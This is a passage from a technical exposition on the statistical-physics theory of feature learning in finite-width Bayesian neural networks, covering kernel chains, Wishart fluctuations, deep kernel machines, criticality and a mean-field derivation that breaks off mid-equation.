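Consider two layers of two neurons each, and two inputs. In layer A, the first neuron has activation 0.8 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$, and the second neuron has the reverse. In layer B, both neurons have activation 0.566 on $x_1$, while on $x_2$ the first has −0.566 and the second has 0.566. Each neuron in layer A responds to only one input and each neuron in layer B responds to both, but the two layers have the same kernel, with 0.32 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The next layer's pre-activations therefore have the same distribution. This is because layer B is layer A rotated by 45 degrees in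 the space of the two neurons, and a vector of Gaussian weights is equally likely to point in any direction in that space. *Deep kernel processes* (Aitchison, Yang and Ober, 2020) shows that such a rotation never changes the kernel.

The argument would fail for non-Gaussian weights. Suppose each weight is $\pm0.707$ with equal probability, which also gives a variance of $1/N$ for $N=2$. On $x_1$, a neuron above layer A receives $\pm0.566$, while one above layer B receives 0 half the time and $\pm0.8$ otherwise. Both inputs have variance 0.32, but their distributions differ. In a wide layer with many active neurons, the central limit theorem makes such differences small, so Gaussian weights are needed mainly to make the result exact.

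The argument holds for any finite set of inputs. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) applies it to the training and test inputs together, because prediction requires a kernel that includes the similarities between test inputs and training inputs.

### A chain of kernels

The activation kernel $Q^{(l)}$ is computed from the pre-activations of layer $l$, and their distribution depends only on $Q^{(l-1)}$. The distribution of $Q^{(l)}$ therefore depends only on $Q^{(l-1)}$ as well. Going up the network from the kernel of the raw inputs, $Q^{(0)}$, we get

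$$p\big(Q^{(1)},\dots,Q^{(L)}\big)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}p\big(Q^{(l)}\,|\,Q^{(l-1)}\big).$$

One can sample a link of this chain by drawing $N$ Gaussian vectors with covariance $Q^{(l-1)}$, applying $\phi$ to every entry, and averaging the products of pairs of entries over the $N$ vectors. The mean of the resulting kernel is the infinite-network kernel recursion applied to $Q^{(l-1)}$. Aitchison and colleagues point out that the density of a link in a finite non-linear network cannot be written in closed form, although its mean is known.

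The pre-activations do have a closed formula. Let $M^{(l)}=\frac1N\sum_i h_ih_i^{\top}$ be the table of pre-activation products in one network, whose average over trained networks is the pre-activation kernel $K^{(l)}$. If $P\le N$, it has the density

$$p\big(M^{(l)}\,|\,Q^{(l-1)}\big)\propto\frac{\big(\det M^{(l)}\big)^{(N-P-1)/2}}{\big(\det Q^{(l-1)}\big)^{N/2}}\,\exp\Big(-\frac N2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[(Q^{(l-1)})^{-1}M^{(l)}\big]\Big),$$

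where Tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. Statisticians call this the *Wishart distribution*. Two neighbouring layers meet only in the trace, as a product of two $P\times P$ tables, one from the activations below and one from the pre-activations above. This is why Seroussi and colleagues need two kernels per layer. If $P>N$, the activation kernel has no inverse, and they add a small positive term that they remove at the end of the calculation.

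In a linear network $Q^{(l)}=M^{(l)}$, so every link of the chain is a Wishart distribution. In a non-linear network $M^{(l)}$ doesn't determine $Q^{(l)}$. For example, if the numbers in layers A and B were pre-activations instead of activations, the two layers would have the same $M$, but after the error function the similarity of $x_1$ with itself would be 0.28 in layer A and 0.33 in layer B.

Training changes the direction of influence but not the form of the coupling. The targets depend on the network only through its outputs, and the outputs depend on the hidden layers only through $Q^{(L)}$. In the posterior, the distribution of a hidden kernel given all the others is therefore

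$$p\big(Q^{(l)}\,|\,\text{all other kernels},y\big)\propto p\big(Q^{(l)}\,|\,Q^{(l-1)}\big)\,p\big(Q^{(l+1)}\,|\,Q^{(l)}\big).$$

An untrained kernel depends only on the kernel below it, but a trained kernel depends on both of its neighbours. In a network with three hidden layers, the targets can influence the first layer only through the second layer's kernel.

### The prior as a mixture of Gaussian processes

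Combining the chain with the readout gives an exact formula for the probability that a random network, with output noise of variance $T$, produces the targets $y$. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* derives it for arbitrary depth and activation function. In the present notation it is

$$p(y)=\int dQ^{(1)}\cdots dQ^{(L)}\;\mathcal N\Big(y;\,0,\,\tfrac1\chi Q^{(L)}+TI\Big)\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}p\big(Q^{(l)}\,|\,Q^{(l-1)}\big).$$

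The Gaussian factor comes from applying the first premise to the readout. Given the top kernel, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance $Q^{(L)}/\chi$, and the noise adds $T$ to the variance of each. The product is the chain, which gives the probability that random weights produce a given sequence of kernels, and the integral sums over all possible sequences.

The formula describes a mixture of Gaussian processes. To draw a function from it, one first draws a kernel for each layer and then draws a function from the Gaussian process with the top kernel. At infinite width every draw gives the same kernels, so the mixture reduces to the NNGP. At finite width the kernels vary, and the mixture is not Gaussian. The ratio $\langle f^4\rangle/\langle f^2\rangle^2$ is 3 for any Gaussian variable with mean zero. In a linear network with three hidden layers of width $N$, it is $3(1+2/N)^3$, which is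 5.18 at width 10 and 3.02 at width 1000.

Learning changes the weight of each component of the mixture. The posterior probability of a sequence of kernels is proportional to the expression under the integral, so kernels that make the targets more probable gain weight. As a toy example, suppose that random networks come in two equally common kinds. Both give $x_1$ and $x_3$ a self-similarity of 0.465, but the similarity between the two inputs is −0.10 in the first kind and −0.33 in the second. With $\chi=1$, $T=0.01$ and targets of $+1$ and $-1$, the posterior probability of the second kind rises from 50 to 69 per cent. If both targets are $+1$, it falls to 2 per cent. The kernels themselves stay the same, but the average similarity moves from −0.215 to −0.26 in the first case and to −0.10 in the second, which is feature learning by the definition used here.

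A network can therefore learn only kernels that its prior contains. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* concludes that a broader distribution of kernels lets the network adapt more strongly to the data.

Predictions work in the same way. For each sequence of kernels, evaluated on the training inputs and a new input $x_*$, the regression formula gives a mean prediction. The network's mean prediction is the average of these over the posterior distribution of the kernels.

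### What the kernels determine

Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* for a quantity if, once the summary is known, the other details give no more information about that quantity. The top activation kernel is sufficient for the outputs. The lower kernels affect the outputs only by changing the probability of each top kernel.

The kernels determine the distribution of a layer's pre-activations, but not the weights or the behaviour of particular neurons. Given $Q^{(l-1)}$ and $Q^{(l)}$, the pre-activations of layer $l$ are Gaussian draws restricted to those that produce $Q^{(l)}$, and the targets provide no further information about them. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, leaves the function and every kernel unchanged, so a layer of 200 neurons has $200!$ equivalent arrangements. One can therefore calculate how often a neuron selective for one class should appear,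 but not which neuron it will be.

Whether the kernels are enough to describe feature learning depends on how one defines it. Corti and colleagues observe that, even for simple networks, researchers have not agreed on which properties of the weights define feature learning. A kernel-based definition leaves out any change that a rotation of the activations can undo.

The argument also applies only to the posterior, since a theory that follows the path of gradient descent needs the gradient kernels too.

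### Deep kernel processes and deep kernel machines

The idea of adaptive layer kernels predates the physics papers. Aitchison and colleagues showed in 2020 that finite Bayesian neural networks are chains of random kernels. So are deep Gaussian processes, which are stacks of Gaussian processes in which each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Aitchison's group wanted to avoid a problem with the posterior over weights. Neurons can be swapped without changing the network's output, so this posterior has a huge number of equivalent peaks, which standard approximations handle poorly. The posterior over kernels does not have this problem.

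They then built a model directly out of kernels, using a related distribution, the inverse Wishart, for each link. With two hidden layers it classified 50.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 47.4 per cent for the infinite-width Gaussian process. On handwritten digits the figures were 97.7 and 96.5 per cent. These are modest gains on easy benchmarks, but the model differs from the infinite-width one only in that its hidden kernels can adapt.

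Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, turned the random kernels into fixed ones that an optimiser can find. To stop the prior from overwhelming the targets at infinite width, they gave the network $N$ output channels and trained each on a copy of the same targets. The contribution of the targets then grows with the width as fast as that of the prior, and the posterior settles on the kernels that maximise

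$$\log p(y\,|\,G_L)-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\nu_l\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathcal N(0,G_l)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal N\big(0,\mathcal K(G_{l-1})\big)\Big).$$

Here $G_l$ is the table of feature products in layer $l$, the counterpart of $K^{(l)}$, and $\mathcal K$ maps it to the covariance for the next layer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\nu_l$ is the relative width of the layer. The first term favours kernels that explain the targets, and each divergence penalises a layer for departing from what the layer below would produce at random. Again, each penalty involves only two adjacent kernels.

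Yang and colleagues call the resulting method a *deep kernel machine*. They trained a deep Gaussian process with two hidden layers of 1024 features on 50 data points. Its kernels changed greatly during training and ended up closely matching the deep kernel machine's optimised kernels. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) extends the method to images, where it reaches about 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Flexible Infinite-Width Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), the coefficient $\nu_l$ controls how much the kernels can adapt, with large values holding them at their infinite-width form.

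In a deep Gaussian process with a suitable covariance function, $G_l$ determines the next covariance exactly. This does not carry over directly to non-linear networks, where $M^{(l)}$ does not determine $Q^{(l)}$. The trained pre-activations can also stop being Gaussian, a case Yang and colleagues treat separately. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* recovers their main results for linear networks, but lets the number of examples grow with the width instead of copying the targets.

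### Do the kernels reduce the number of variables?

An order parameter should be simpler than the system it summarises. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* objects that when $P$ grows in proportion to $N$, replacing $N\times N$ weight matrices with $P\times P$ kernels does not reduce the number of variables, and that the kernel equations are hard to solve numerically.

The weight count supports the objection. A network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 200 neurons, the width in many of that paper's experiments, has 317,000 weights.

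| Training examples | Numbers in the five activation kernels | Relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,375 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 100,500 | 0.32 |
| 1000 | 2,502,500 | 7.9 |

Beyond about 355 examples, the kernels contain more numbers than the weights. Each activation kernel also has a conjugate kernel in the equations, which doubles the total. A larger network does not help if $P/N$ stays the same, because a hidden weight matrix has $N^2$ entries and a kernel has about $P^2/2$, so the ratio of kernel entries to weight entries stays at $\frac12(P/N)^2$.

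A kernel on many inputs also keeps most of the information in the activations. With 1000 examples and 200 neurons, the activations of one layer are 200,000 numbers, and the kernel determines them up to a rotation of the neurons. Such a rotation has $200\times199/2=19,900$ free parameters, about a tenth of the number of activations.

Sufficiency alone therefore does not simplify the problem once $P$ is comparable to $N$. Kernels still help because they vary little between trained networks, so a theory needs one value for each kernel entry instead of a distribution over 317,000 weights. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* instead approximately replaces the kernels with at most one number per layer.

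### As many examples as weights

If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, and hence to $N^2$, kernels on the training set become too large to be useful order parameters. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues study this regime, which they call the interpolation regime, for one hidden layer in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025). Their simulated network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons has 11,250 weights below the readout. The conditional-Gaussian argument is still correct, but at two examples per weight the training-set kernel would have 253 million distinct entries, more than 20,000 times the number of weights.

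Their order parameters are instead *overlaps* between the weights of the trained network and those of a teacher, a second network of the same architecture that generates the targets. The overlap of neuron $i$ in the trained network with neuron $j$ in the teacher is $\Omega_{ij}=\sum_k W_{ik}W'_{jk}$, which is near 1 if the two neurons have the same weights and near 0 if they are unrelated. A kernel compares two inputs within one network by averaging over neurons, whereas an overlap compares two networks after averaging over inputs. With few examples, it is more useful to keep the inputs and integrate over the weights, but with $N^2$ random examples it is more useful to integrate over the inputs.

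For Gaussian inputs, the overlaps determine how well the outputs $f$ and $f'$ of the two networks agree. If the networks share the readout weights $a$, the average product of their outputs is

$$\langle f(x)f'(x)\rangle_x=\sum_{m\ge1}\frac{\mu_m^2}{m!}\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,\Omega_{ij}^{\,m},$$

where the numbers $\mu_m$ describe the linear part of the activation function ($m=1$), its quadratic part ($m=2$) and so on. With 150 inputs, the linear part of the teacher's function has 150 unknown coefficients, the quadratic part 11,325 and the cubic part 573,800. Some 22,500 examples are plenty for the first and comparable to the second, but far too few for the third. The cubic and higher parts therefore act as noise, unless the trained network finds the teacher's 11,250 weights, which generate all the parts at once.

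Barbier and colleagues predict that this happens abruptly. Below a critical number of examples, the network learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the target, and its neurons have no overlap with the teacher's. Above it, individual neurons align with individual teacher neurons, starting with those that have the largest readout weights. They call this alignment *specialisation*. If the activation function is purely quadratic and the weights are Gaussian, rotating the hidden neurons can leave the targets unchanged, and specialisation never occurs.

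The predictions agree closely with simulations, although the formulas assume, without proof, that the outputs are jointly Gaussian over random inputs. The specialised solution can be hard to reach. For ReLU networks with equal readout weights, sampling that started from the teacher's weights stayed there, but sampling from a random start remained at the unspecialised solution. Where the standard algorithms did find specialisation, the training time grew exponentially with the input dimension.

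The same group extends the theory to deeper networks in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), where specialisation starts in the layers nearest the input and spreads upwards. They argue that the regime matters in practice because developers of large language models increase training tokens and parameters in equal proportion. But the overlap approach assumes a teacher and a known input distribution, whereas the kernel chain accepts any fixed dataset. The number of overlaps also grows with depth, and for three or more hidden layers Barbier and colleagues restrict the theory to activation functions without linear or quadratic parts, which excludes the ReLU and the error function.

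## What it means for a kernel to fluctuate weakly

Kernels simplify the theory of trained networks only if they vary little from one network to the next, which can refer to the individual entries or to the matrix as a whole. Every entry can lie within a few per cent of its average while the whole matrix is far from its average, and the distinction matters as soon as the number of examples is comparable to the width.

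### Neurons, networks and training sets

The fluctuation of a kernel is the deviation of one network's kernel from the average over networks:

$$\delta Q^{(l)}(x,x')=Q^{(l)}(x,x')-\big\langle Q^{(l)}(x,x')\big\rangle.$$

For untrained networks the average is over random weights, and for trained ones it is over the posterior with a fixed training set. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* measures deviations from the infinite-width kernel instead of from this average. Without training, the two reference points differ only by order $1/N$, which is smaller than the fluctuation. After training, a deviation from the infinite-width kernel includes both noise and what the network has learned.

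Part of the variation arises because a kernel entry averages over only $N$ neurons, and widening the layer removes it.

Networks trained on the same data also end up with different weights, so their kernels differ. Averaging over many trained networks removes these differences, and the networks can all come from one long run of noisy training. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* discards the first 50,000 steps and then takes a network every 1,000 steps, so that successive networks are nearly independent. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* uses about ten million samples per data point in its simulations. The error of the average falls as one over the square root of the number of independent samples.

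In an untrained network, the kernel varies between weight samples because the number of neurons is finite, and this variation vanishes as the width grows. After training, the variation can persist even in wide networks. If two very different solutions fit the targets equally well, trained networks of any width fall into two groups, and adding neurons doesn't bring the groups together.

The training set is a separate source of variation. Suppose the inputs are lists of 100 random entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The similarity $x\cdot x'/d$ of two such inputs has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 at any network width. Only averaging over training sets removes this variation, so the experiments in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* average over ten sets. Helias and colleagues hold the training set fixed throughout their theory, while Ringel and colleagues also treat theories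 that average over the data distribution.

### One entry

The activation kernel of an untrained first hidden layer is an average of $N$ independent terms, so its variance is the variance of one term divided by $N$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,Q^{(1)}(x,x')=\frac1N\Big(\big\langle\phi(u)^2\phi(v)^2\big\rangle-\big\langle\phi(u)\phi(v)\big\rangle^2\Big).$$

In the worked example with the error function, the pre-activations on $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent, so their similarity has mean 0 and variance $0.465^2/N$, or a standard deviation of 0.033 at width 200. The similarity of an input with itself has mean 0.465 and standard deviation 0.025 at the same width. Making the layer four times as wide halves both standard deviations.

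In deeper layers the same formula applies once the kernel below is fixed, but that kernel also fluctuates, and part of its fluctuation carries over to the next layer. In a linear network, the self-similarity of an input in layer $l$ has relative variance $(1+2/N)^l-1$, or about $2l/N$. At width 200 the relative spread is 10 per cent in the first layer and 17 per cent in the third.

*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* gives the general rule that the $k$-th cumulant of a kernel (the second is the variance, the third measures asymmetry) shrinks with layer width $N$ as $N^{1-k}$. An entry of a wide layer's kernel is therefore nearly Gaussian close to its mean, and its distribution narrows as $1/\sqrt N$.

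### The whole matrix

For a linear first layer, the kernel $M$ of one random network follows the Wishart distribution exactly. Its mean is $V$, the covariance of the pre-activations on the $P$ inputs, and its entries have variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\,M_{\mu\nu}=\frac{V_{\mu\nu}^2+V_{\mu\mu}V_{\nu\nu}}{N}.$$

If $V$ is the identity matrix, each input has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with the others. At width 200, the diagonal entries of $M$ are then $1\pm0.10$ and the off-diagonal entries are $0\pm0.07$.

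A single direction behaves equally well. Choose a list $s$ of $P$ numbers before drawing the network, for example the targets. The number $s^{\top}Ms$ measures how strongly the layer responds along $s$, and

$$\frac{s^{\top}Ms}{s^{\top}Vs}=\frac1N\chi^2_N,$$

where $\chi^2_N$ is the sum of the squares of $N$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The ratio has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 10 per cent at width 200. $P$ does not appear in this law. It holds even if there are more examples than neurons, when $M$ has no inverse and no density.

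With $P=100$ and $N=200$, the squared deviations of the matrix's 10,000 entries add up to $P(P+1)/N=50.5$ on average, while the squared entries of the mean $V$ add up to 100. The distance between $M$ and its mean is therefore about 71 per cent of the size of the mean, although hardly any entry is off by more than 0.3. The deviation is also large in directions chosen after seeing the kernel. As in the earlier example with half as many examples as neurons, chance alone stretches the kernel to about 2.9 times its mean in one direction and shrinks it to about 0.09 of its mean in another.

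The peak of the distribution lies somewhere else again. Setting the derivative of the Wishart density to zero gives the most probable matrix,

$$M^*=\frac{N-P-1}{N}\,V.$$

In the example, $M^*$ is $0.495\,V$, about half the mean. A random network almost never has a kernel close to $M^*$. The trace of $M$ is $100\pm1$, while that of $M^*$ is 49.5. The density is highest at $M^*$, but the region around it has so little volume that its total probability is negligible. Similarly, the density of a vector of 100 independent standard Gaussian numbers peaks at zero, but the vector's length is almost always close to 10. The location of the peak also depends on how one measures volume in the space of matrices. With a measure based on relative changes instead of absolute ones, the same distribution peaks at $V$.

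One useful property of $M^*$ is that its inverse equals the average of the inverses, $\langle M^{-1}\rangle=2.02\,V^{-1}$. This is the same doubling as in the earlier linear network with half as many examples as neurons. For a fixed direction $s$, $s^{\top}M^{-1}s$ varies by only about 14 per cent between networks, but its average is about twice the value computed from the mean matrix $V$, so a quantity can fluctuate weakly and still differ from the value the mean kernel gives. Output noise reduces this difference because adding $TI$ to the kernel limits the influence of its small eigenvalues.

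### The proportional limit

Whether the whole matrix converges to its mean depends on how the network grows. If $P$ is fixed and $N\to\infty$, the entries, the directions and the whole matrix all converge to their means. With 10 examples and width 1000, the relative distance between $M$ and $V$ is already 10 per cent. In the proportional limit, entries and fixed directions still converge, but the whole matrix does not, because the relative distance between $M$ and $V$ tends to $\sqrt{P/N}$.

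According to *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, its equations for the most probable kernels are exact in the proportional limit. The derivation replaces the logarithm of the kernel distribution by its *rate function*, which describes, to leading order, how fast the probability of an unlikely value decays exponentially with $N$. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem justifies this step when the number of variables stays fixed while their distribution narrows as $N$ grows. Here that condition does not hold, because the number of kernel entries grows as $N^2$.

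Helias and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, checked the step against the Wishart distribution. The rate function contains $\frac N2\ln\det M$, while the logarithm of the exact density contains $\frac{N-P-1}{2}\ln\det M$. The two agree if $P$ is much smaller than $N$. They also agree in the proportional limit if the number of entries per input, $d$, stays fixed, because the kernel then varies in only $d$ directions and $d$ replaces $P$ in the correction. With $d=10$ and $N=200$, the correction is about 5 per cent. Images of 784 pixels fed into 200 neurons do not meet the condition unless a few directions carry most of the variation between images.

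The error is easy to calculate for the earlier linear network with one hidden layer of width 1000 and 500 examples. All numbers are relative to the infinite-width kernel.

| Kernel after training | Along the targets | In other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Solution of the rate-function equations | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Peak of the exact density | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| Average over trained networks | 2.19 | 1.00 |

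The rate-function equations give neither the peak of the exact density nor the exact average, and these gaps remain as $N$ and $P$ grow in proportion. They still approximate the average well, since they account for 84 per cent of the change along the targets and are correct elsewhere.

*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* also reports a numerical test on a linear network with one hidden layer. Each input had 1000 entries of $\pm1$, and each entry was $+1$ with probability 0.3 in one class and 0.7 in the other. For widths from 100 to 1000 at fixed $P/N$, the theoretical kernel approached the sampled kernel as the width grew, and the infinite-width kernel was always further from the sampled kernel than the theoretical one was. The comparison used the squared error averaged over entries. In the example above, an error of 0.19 along the targets amounts to roughly 0.0001 per entry,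 and that figure falls as the network grows while the error in the eigenvalue stays the same. The test therefore supports the equations as a good approximation but cannot show that they are exact.

Less is established for non-linear layers. Their kernel equations can be solved only to first order in the correction, which requires $P/N\ll1$. To reach narrower networks, the 2024 paper starts from a very wide one and reduces the width in steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* treats the kernels of a deep network as Wishart-distributed, an approximation it acknowledges is not exact in the proportional limit.

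### Why a kernel that hardly fluctuates can still adapt

Wide networks learn features even though their kernels vary little after training. Such weak fluctuation seems to rule out feature learning, because if every random network had exactly the same kernel, keeping only the networks that fit the targets would leave the kernel unchanged.

This happens because the posterior reweights the mixture of kernels in the prior. A large change in the kernels lowers the log prior by an amount of order $N$ and can raise the log likelihood by an amount of order $P$. At infinite width the prior term dominates, so the kernels stay fixed. When $P$ is comparable to $N$, the prior term no longer dominates, and fitting the data can change the kernels substantially.

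The same linear example shows the balance. Let $u$ be the factor by which training enlarges the kernel along the targets, whose eigenvalue is $\lambda=0.25$. In the rate-function approximation, the logarithm of the posterior probability is, up to terms that hardly depend on $u$,

$$-\frac N2\big(u-1-\ln u\big)-\frac{P}{2\lambda u}.$$

At $u=1$, the kernel of a typical random network, the first term is 0 and the second is −1000. At $u=2$, they are −153 and −500. The kernel of a random network doubles with a probability of only about $e^{-153}$, but the better fit contributes a factor of $e^{500}$, and the total peaks at $u=2$.

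The kernel fluctuates little around each of these values, with $u$ at $1\pm0.045$ among random networks and $2\pm0.05$ among trained ones. Training shifts the kernel by 22 of its original standard deviations, but the relative spread stays below 5 per cent. If the width were a million, with the same 500 examples, the peak would be at $u=1.002$, and training would leave the kernel practically unchanged.

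For small shifts there is a general formula. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* derives it for any activation function, and with one hidden layer it reads

$$\langle Q_{\mu\nu}\rangle_{\text{trained}}-\langle Q_{\mu\nu}\rangle_{\text{untrained}}\approx\sum_{\rho,\sigma}\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q_{\mu\nu},Q_{\rho\sigma}\big)\,\tilde Q_{\rho\sigma}.$$

The covariance describes how the kernel entries fluctuate together across random networks. The conjugate kernel $\tilde Q$ is the change in the data term per unit change in each kernel entry, so it carries the error signal. In deeper networks, a further term accounts for the shift in the kernel of the layer below.

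This formula ties the kernel's adaptation to its fluctuations, so a kernel with zero covariance cannot move, whatever the targets are. Similarly, a soft spring fluctuates more than a stiff one at the same temperature and stretches further under the same weight. For kernels, the covariance is of order $1/N$ and the combined pull of the data along the targets is of order $P$, so the relative shift is of order $P/N$, while the fluctuation is of order $1/\sqrt N$. If $P$ is proportional to $N$, the shift stays finite as $N$ grows and the fluctuation vanishes.

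A first-order formula has limits. In the linear example with $P/N=0.5$, evaluating $\tilde Q$ at the shifted kernel gives $u=1.70$ instead of 2. Treating the prior as a Gaussian with the correct variance is also inaccurate, since it gives a penalty of 250 for $u=2$ instead of 153. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* argues more generally that trained networks lie far out in the tail of the prior, so a theory has to describe the tail accurately, not just the variance. The paper's samples from the prior of deep error-function and ReLU networks showed the same asymmetry in the overall scale of the kernel. Strong shrinkage was much rarer than strong growth, and a Gaussian captured neither tail.

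Experiments in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* are consistent with the link between fluctuation and adaptation. In one task, the target depends on whether two features of the input agree (the XOR rule), so neither feature alone predicts it. The networks had three hidden layers and 12 training examples with 100 entries each. The paper measures adaptation by the alignment of the output kernel with the table of target products $y_\mu y_\nu$, a cosine similarity that ignores overall scale. Alignment rose above its infinite-width value as the networks became narrower and as the number of examples grew. The theory matched the sampled networks until the layers were too narrow or the examples too many for its first-order approximation. It also matched networks of width 2000 that learned to tell handwritten zeros from threes.

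At width $N = 500$ with $P = 12$ examples, $P/N$ is 0.024 and $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.045. The learned shift is about as large as the chance variation between networks, so we would not expect to see it reliably in a single trained network.

### Order, chaos and the size of fluctuations

Making a network narrower increases the fluctuations of its kernels. Changing the variance of its weights can also increase them, and in deep networks this effect can be large.

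In a network whose hidden weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, a small difference between two inputs can shrink or grow with depth. When $\sigma_w^2$ is small, each layer makes the two responses more alike, until they are almost identical in a deep network. Physicists call this the *ordered* phase. When $\sigma_w^2$ is large, each layer magnifies the difference, until the similarity of the responses no longer depends on the similarity of the inputs. This is the *chaotic* phase. At the boundary between the phases, called the *critical point* or edge of chaos, a small difference passes through many layers almost unchanged.

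The kernel recursion gives the rate. If the self-similarities stay fixed, a small change in the similarity of two inputs is multiplied in each layer by

$$R=\sigma_w^2\,\big\langle\phi'(u)\,\phi'(v)\big\rangle.$$

The same factor $R$ multiplies the conjugate kernel at each layer as it propagates back from the output. Each layer also adds noise with variance of order $1/N$ to the kernel and multiplies the variance of the noise from earlier layers by $R^2$. In the ordered phase, the noise from earlier layers decays. At the critical point $R=1$, so that noise persists and the total variance grows in proportion to depth.

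*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* uses the error function with a bias variance of 0.05, for which the critical value of $\sigma_w^2$ is about 1.38. The table gives $R$ for nearly identical inputs in a network of 20 layers. The last column assumes that every layer adds the same amount of noise.

| $\sigma_w^2$ | $R$ per layer | Error signal left after 19 layers | Kernel variance, in units of one layer's noise |
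|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.0001 | 1.6 |
| 0.825 | 0.78 | 0.009 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 5.6 |
| 1.38 | 1.00 | about 1 | 20 |

Near the critical point, the prior contains a wider range of kernels, and the error signal reaches the lowest layers. Both effects should strengthen adaptation there.

However, the trained networks adapted most when $\sigma_w^2$ was well below its critical value of 1.38. In an experiment with 20 layers of width 500 and 12 XOR examples, alignment with the targets in layers 10, 15 and 20 kept rising as $\sigma_w^2$ decreased past 1.38, then peaked and dropped abruptly.

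The error signal also depends on $\sigma_w^2$. It starts at the output, where it is large if the output kernel is small in the direction that separates the classes. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs shrink by the factor $R$ in every layer, so the output kernel hardly separates the classes and the network misses its targets by more. The error signal at the output then grows faster than backpropagation through the layers weakens it.

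This stops once the remaining difference falls below the noise variance $T$, which was 0.001 in the experiment. Beyond that point the initial signal no longer grows, while the losses on the way down keep increasing. A rough estimate approximately matches the turning point. At $\sigma_w^2=0.825$, a difference of 0.2 in similarity at the bottom shrinks to about 0.0014 over 20 layers, which is close to $T$.

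With only three hidden layers, little of the error signal is lost on the way down, so the effect of its larger size should dominate. In the three-layer XOR networks, adaptation did become stronger as the weight variance fell. For such shallow networks, the distance from the critical point predicts poorly how much the kernels will adapt.

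## Replacing the kernels by their means

A wide layer has nearly the same kernel in every network trained on the same data, but that common kernel depends on the targets. To calculate it, theorists use mean-field theory, the method behind the magnet equation $m=\tanh(Jm/T)$. Two atoms in a magnet influence each other through the product of their directions, $s_is_j$. Writing each direction as its average $m$ plus a fluctuation gives

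$$s_is_j=m\,s_i+m\,s_j-m^2+(s_i-m)(s_j-m).$$

Mean-field theory drops the last term, the product of the two fluctuations. Each atom is then subject only to the constant pull that leads to the magnet equation.

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) applies this idea to the neurons of a network. Each neuron responds to the average output of the others, and neurons drawn from the resulting distribution must reproduce that average. The kernel theory applies the same idea to whole layers.

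### The joint distribution of a two-layer network

Take a network with two layers of weights, one below the $N$ hidden neurons and one for the readout. The list $h_i$ holds the pre-activations of neuron $i$ on the $P$ training inputs, and $f$ holds the $P$ outputs. The readout weights have variance $1/(\chi N)$ and the noise has variance $T/\chi$. After training, the outputs and pre-activations have the joint distribution

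$$p(f,h\,|\,y)\;\propto\;e^{-\frac{\chi}{2T}|f-y|^2}\;\mathcal N\big(f;0,\tfrac1\chi Q\big)\;\prod_{i=1}^N\mathcal N\big(h_i;0,Q^{(0)}\big),\qquad Q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(h_i)\phi(h_i)^{\top}.$$

The first factor is larger when the outputs are closer to the targets. The last is the prior of the hidden neurons, under which they are independent. The middle factor connects the two layers and is hard to work with because it contains the inverse of the matrix $Q$, which depends on every neuron.

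An identity for Gaussians removes the inverse. It introduces an *auxiliary field*, a list $t$ with one number for each training input:

$$\mathcal N\big(f;0,\tfrac1\chi Q\big)=\int\frac{dt}{(2\pi)^P}\;\exp\Big(i\,t\cdot f-\frac1{2\chi}\sum_{\mu,\nu}t_\mu t_\nu\,Q_{\mu\nu}\Big).$$

The joint distribution of $f$, $t$ and $h$ is then proportional to $e^{-S}$, where

$$S=\frac{\chi}{2T}|f-y|^2-i\,t\cdot f+\frac1{2\chi}\sum_{\mu,\nu}t_\mu t_\nu\,Q_{\mu\nu}+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^Nh_i^{\top}\big(Q^{(0)}\big)^{-1}h_i.$$

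Physicists call $S$ the *action*. Everything so far is exact. A single term now couples the layers, a product of two $P\times P$ matrices, $t_\mu t_\nu$ from the output and $Q_{\mu\nu}$ from the hidden layer.

The auxiliary field also has a meaning. If $Q$ is held fixed, the average of $t_\mu$ is $i\chi\delta_\mu$, where

$$\delta=(Q+TI)^{-1}y=\frac{y-\bar f}{T}$$

is the list of remaining training errors divided by $T$. So $t$ carries the error signal, with a factor $i$ that comes from the identity. Because of that factor, the average of $t_\mu t_\nu$ contains the product of two errors with a minus sign.

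### Dropping the product of two fluctuations

Now write each table as its mean plus a fluctuation, $Q_{\mu\nu}=\bar Q_{\mu\nu}+\Delta Q_{\mu\nu}$ and $t_\mu t_\nu=A_{\mu\nu}+\Delta A_{\mu\nu}$. Their product becomes

$$t_\mu t_\nu\,Q_{\mu\nu}=A_{\mu\nu}\,Q_{\mu\nu}+t_\mu t_\nu\,\bar Q_{\mu\nu}-A_{\mu\nu}\bar Q_{\mu\nu}+\Delta A_{\mu\nu}\,\Delta Q_{\mu\nu}.$$

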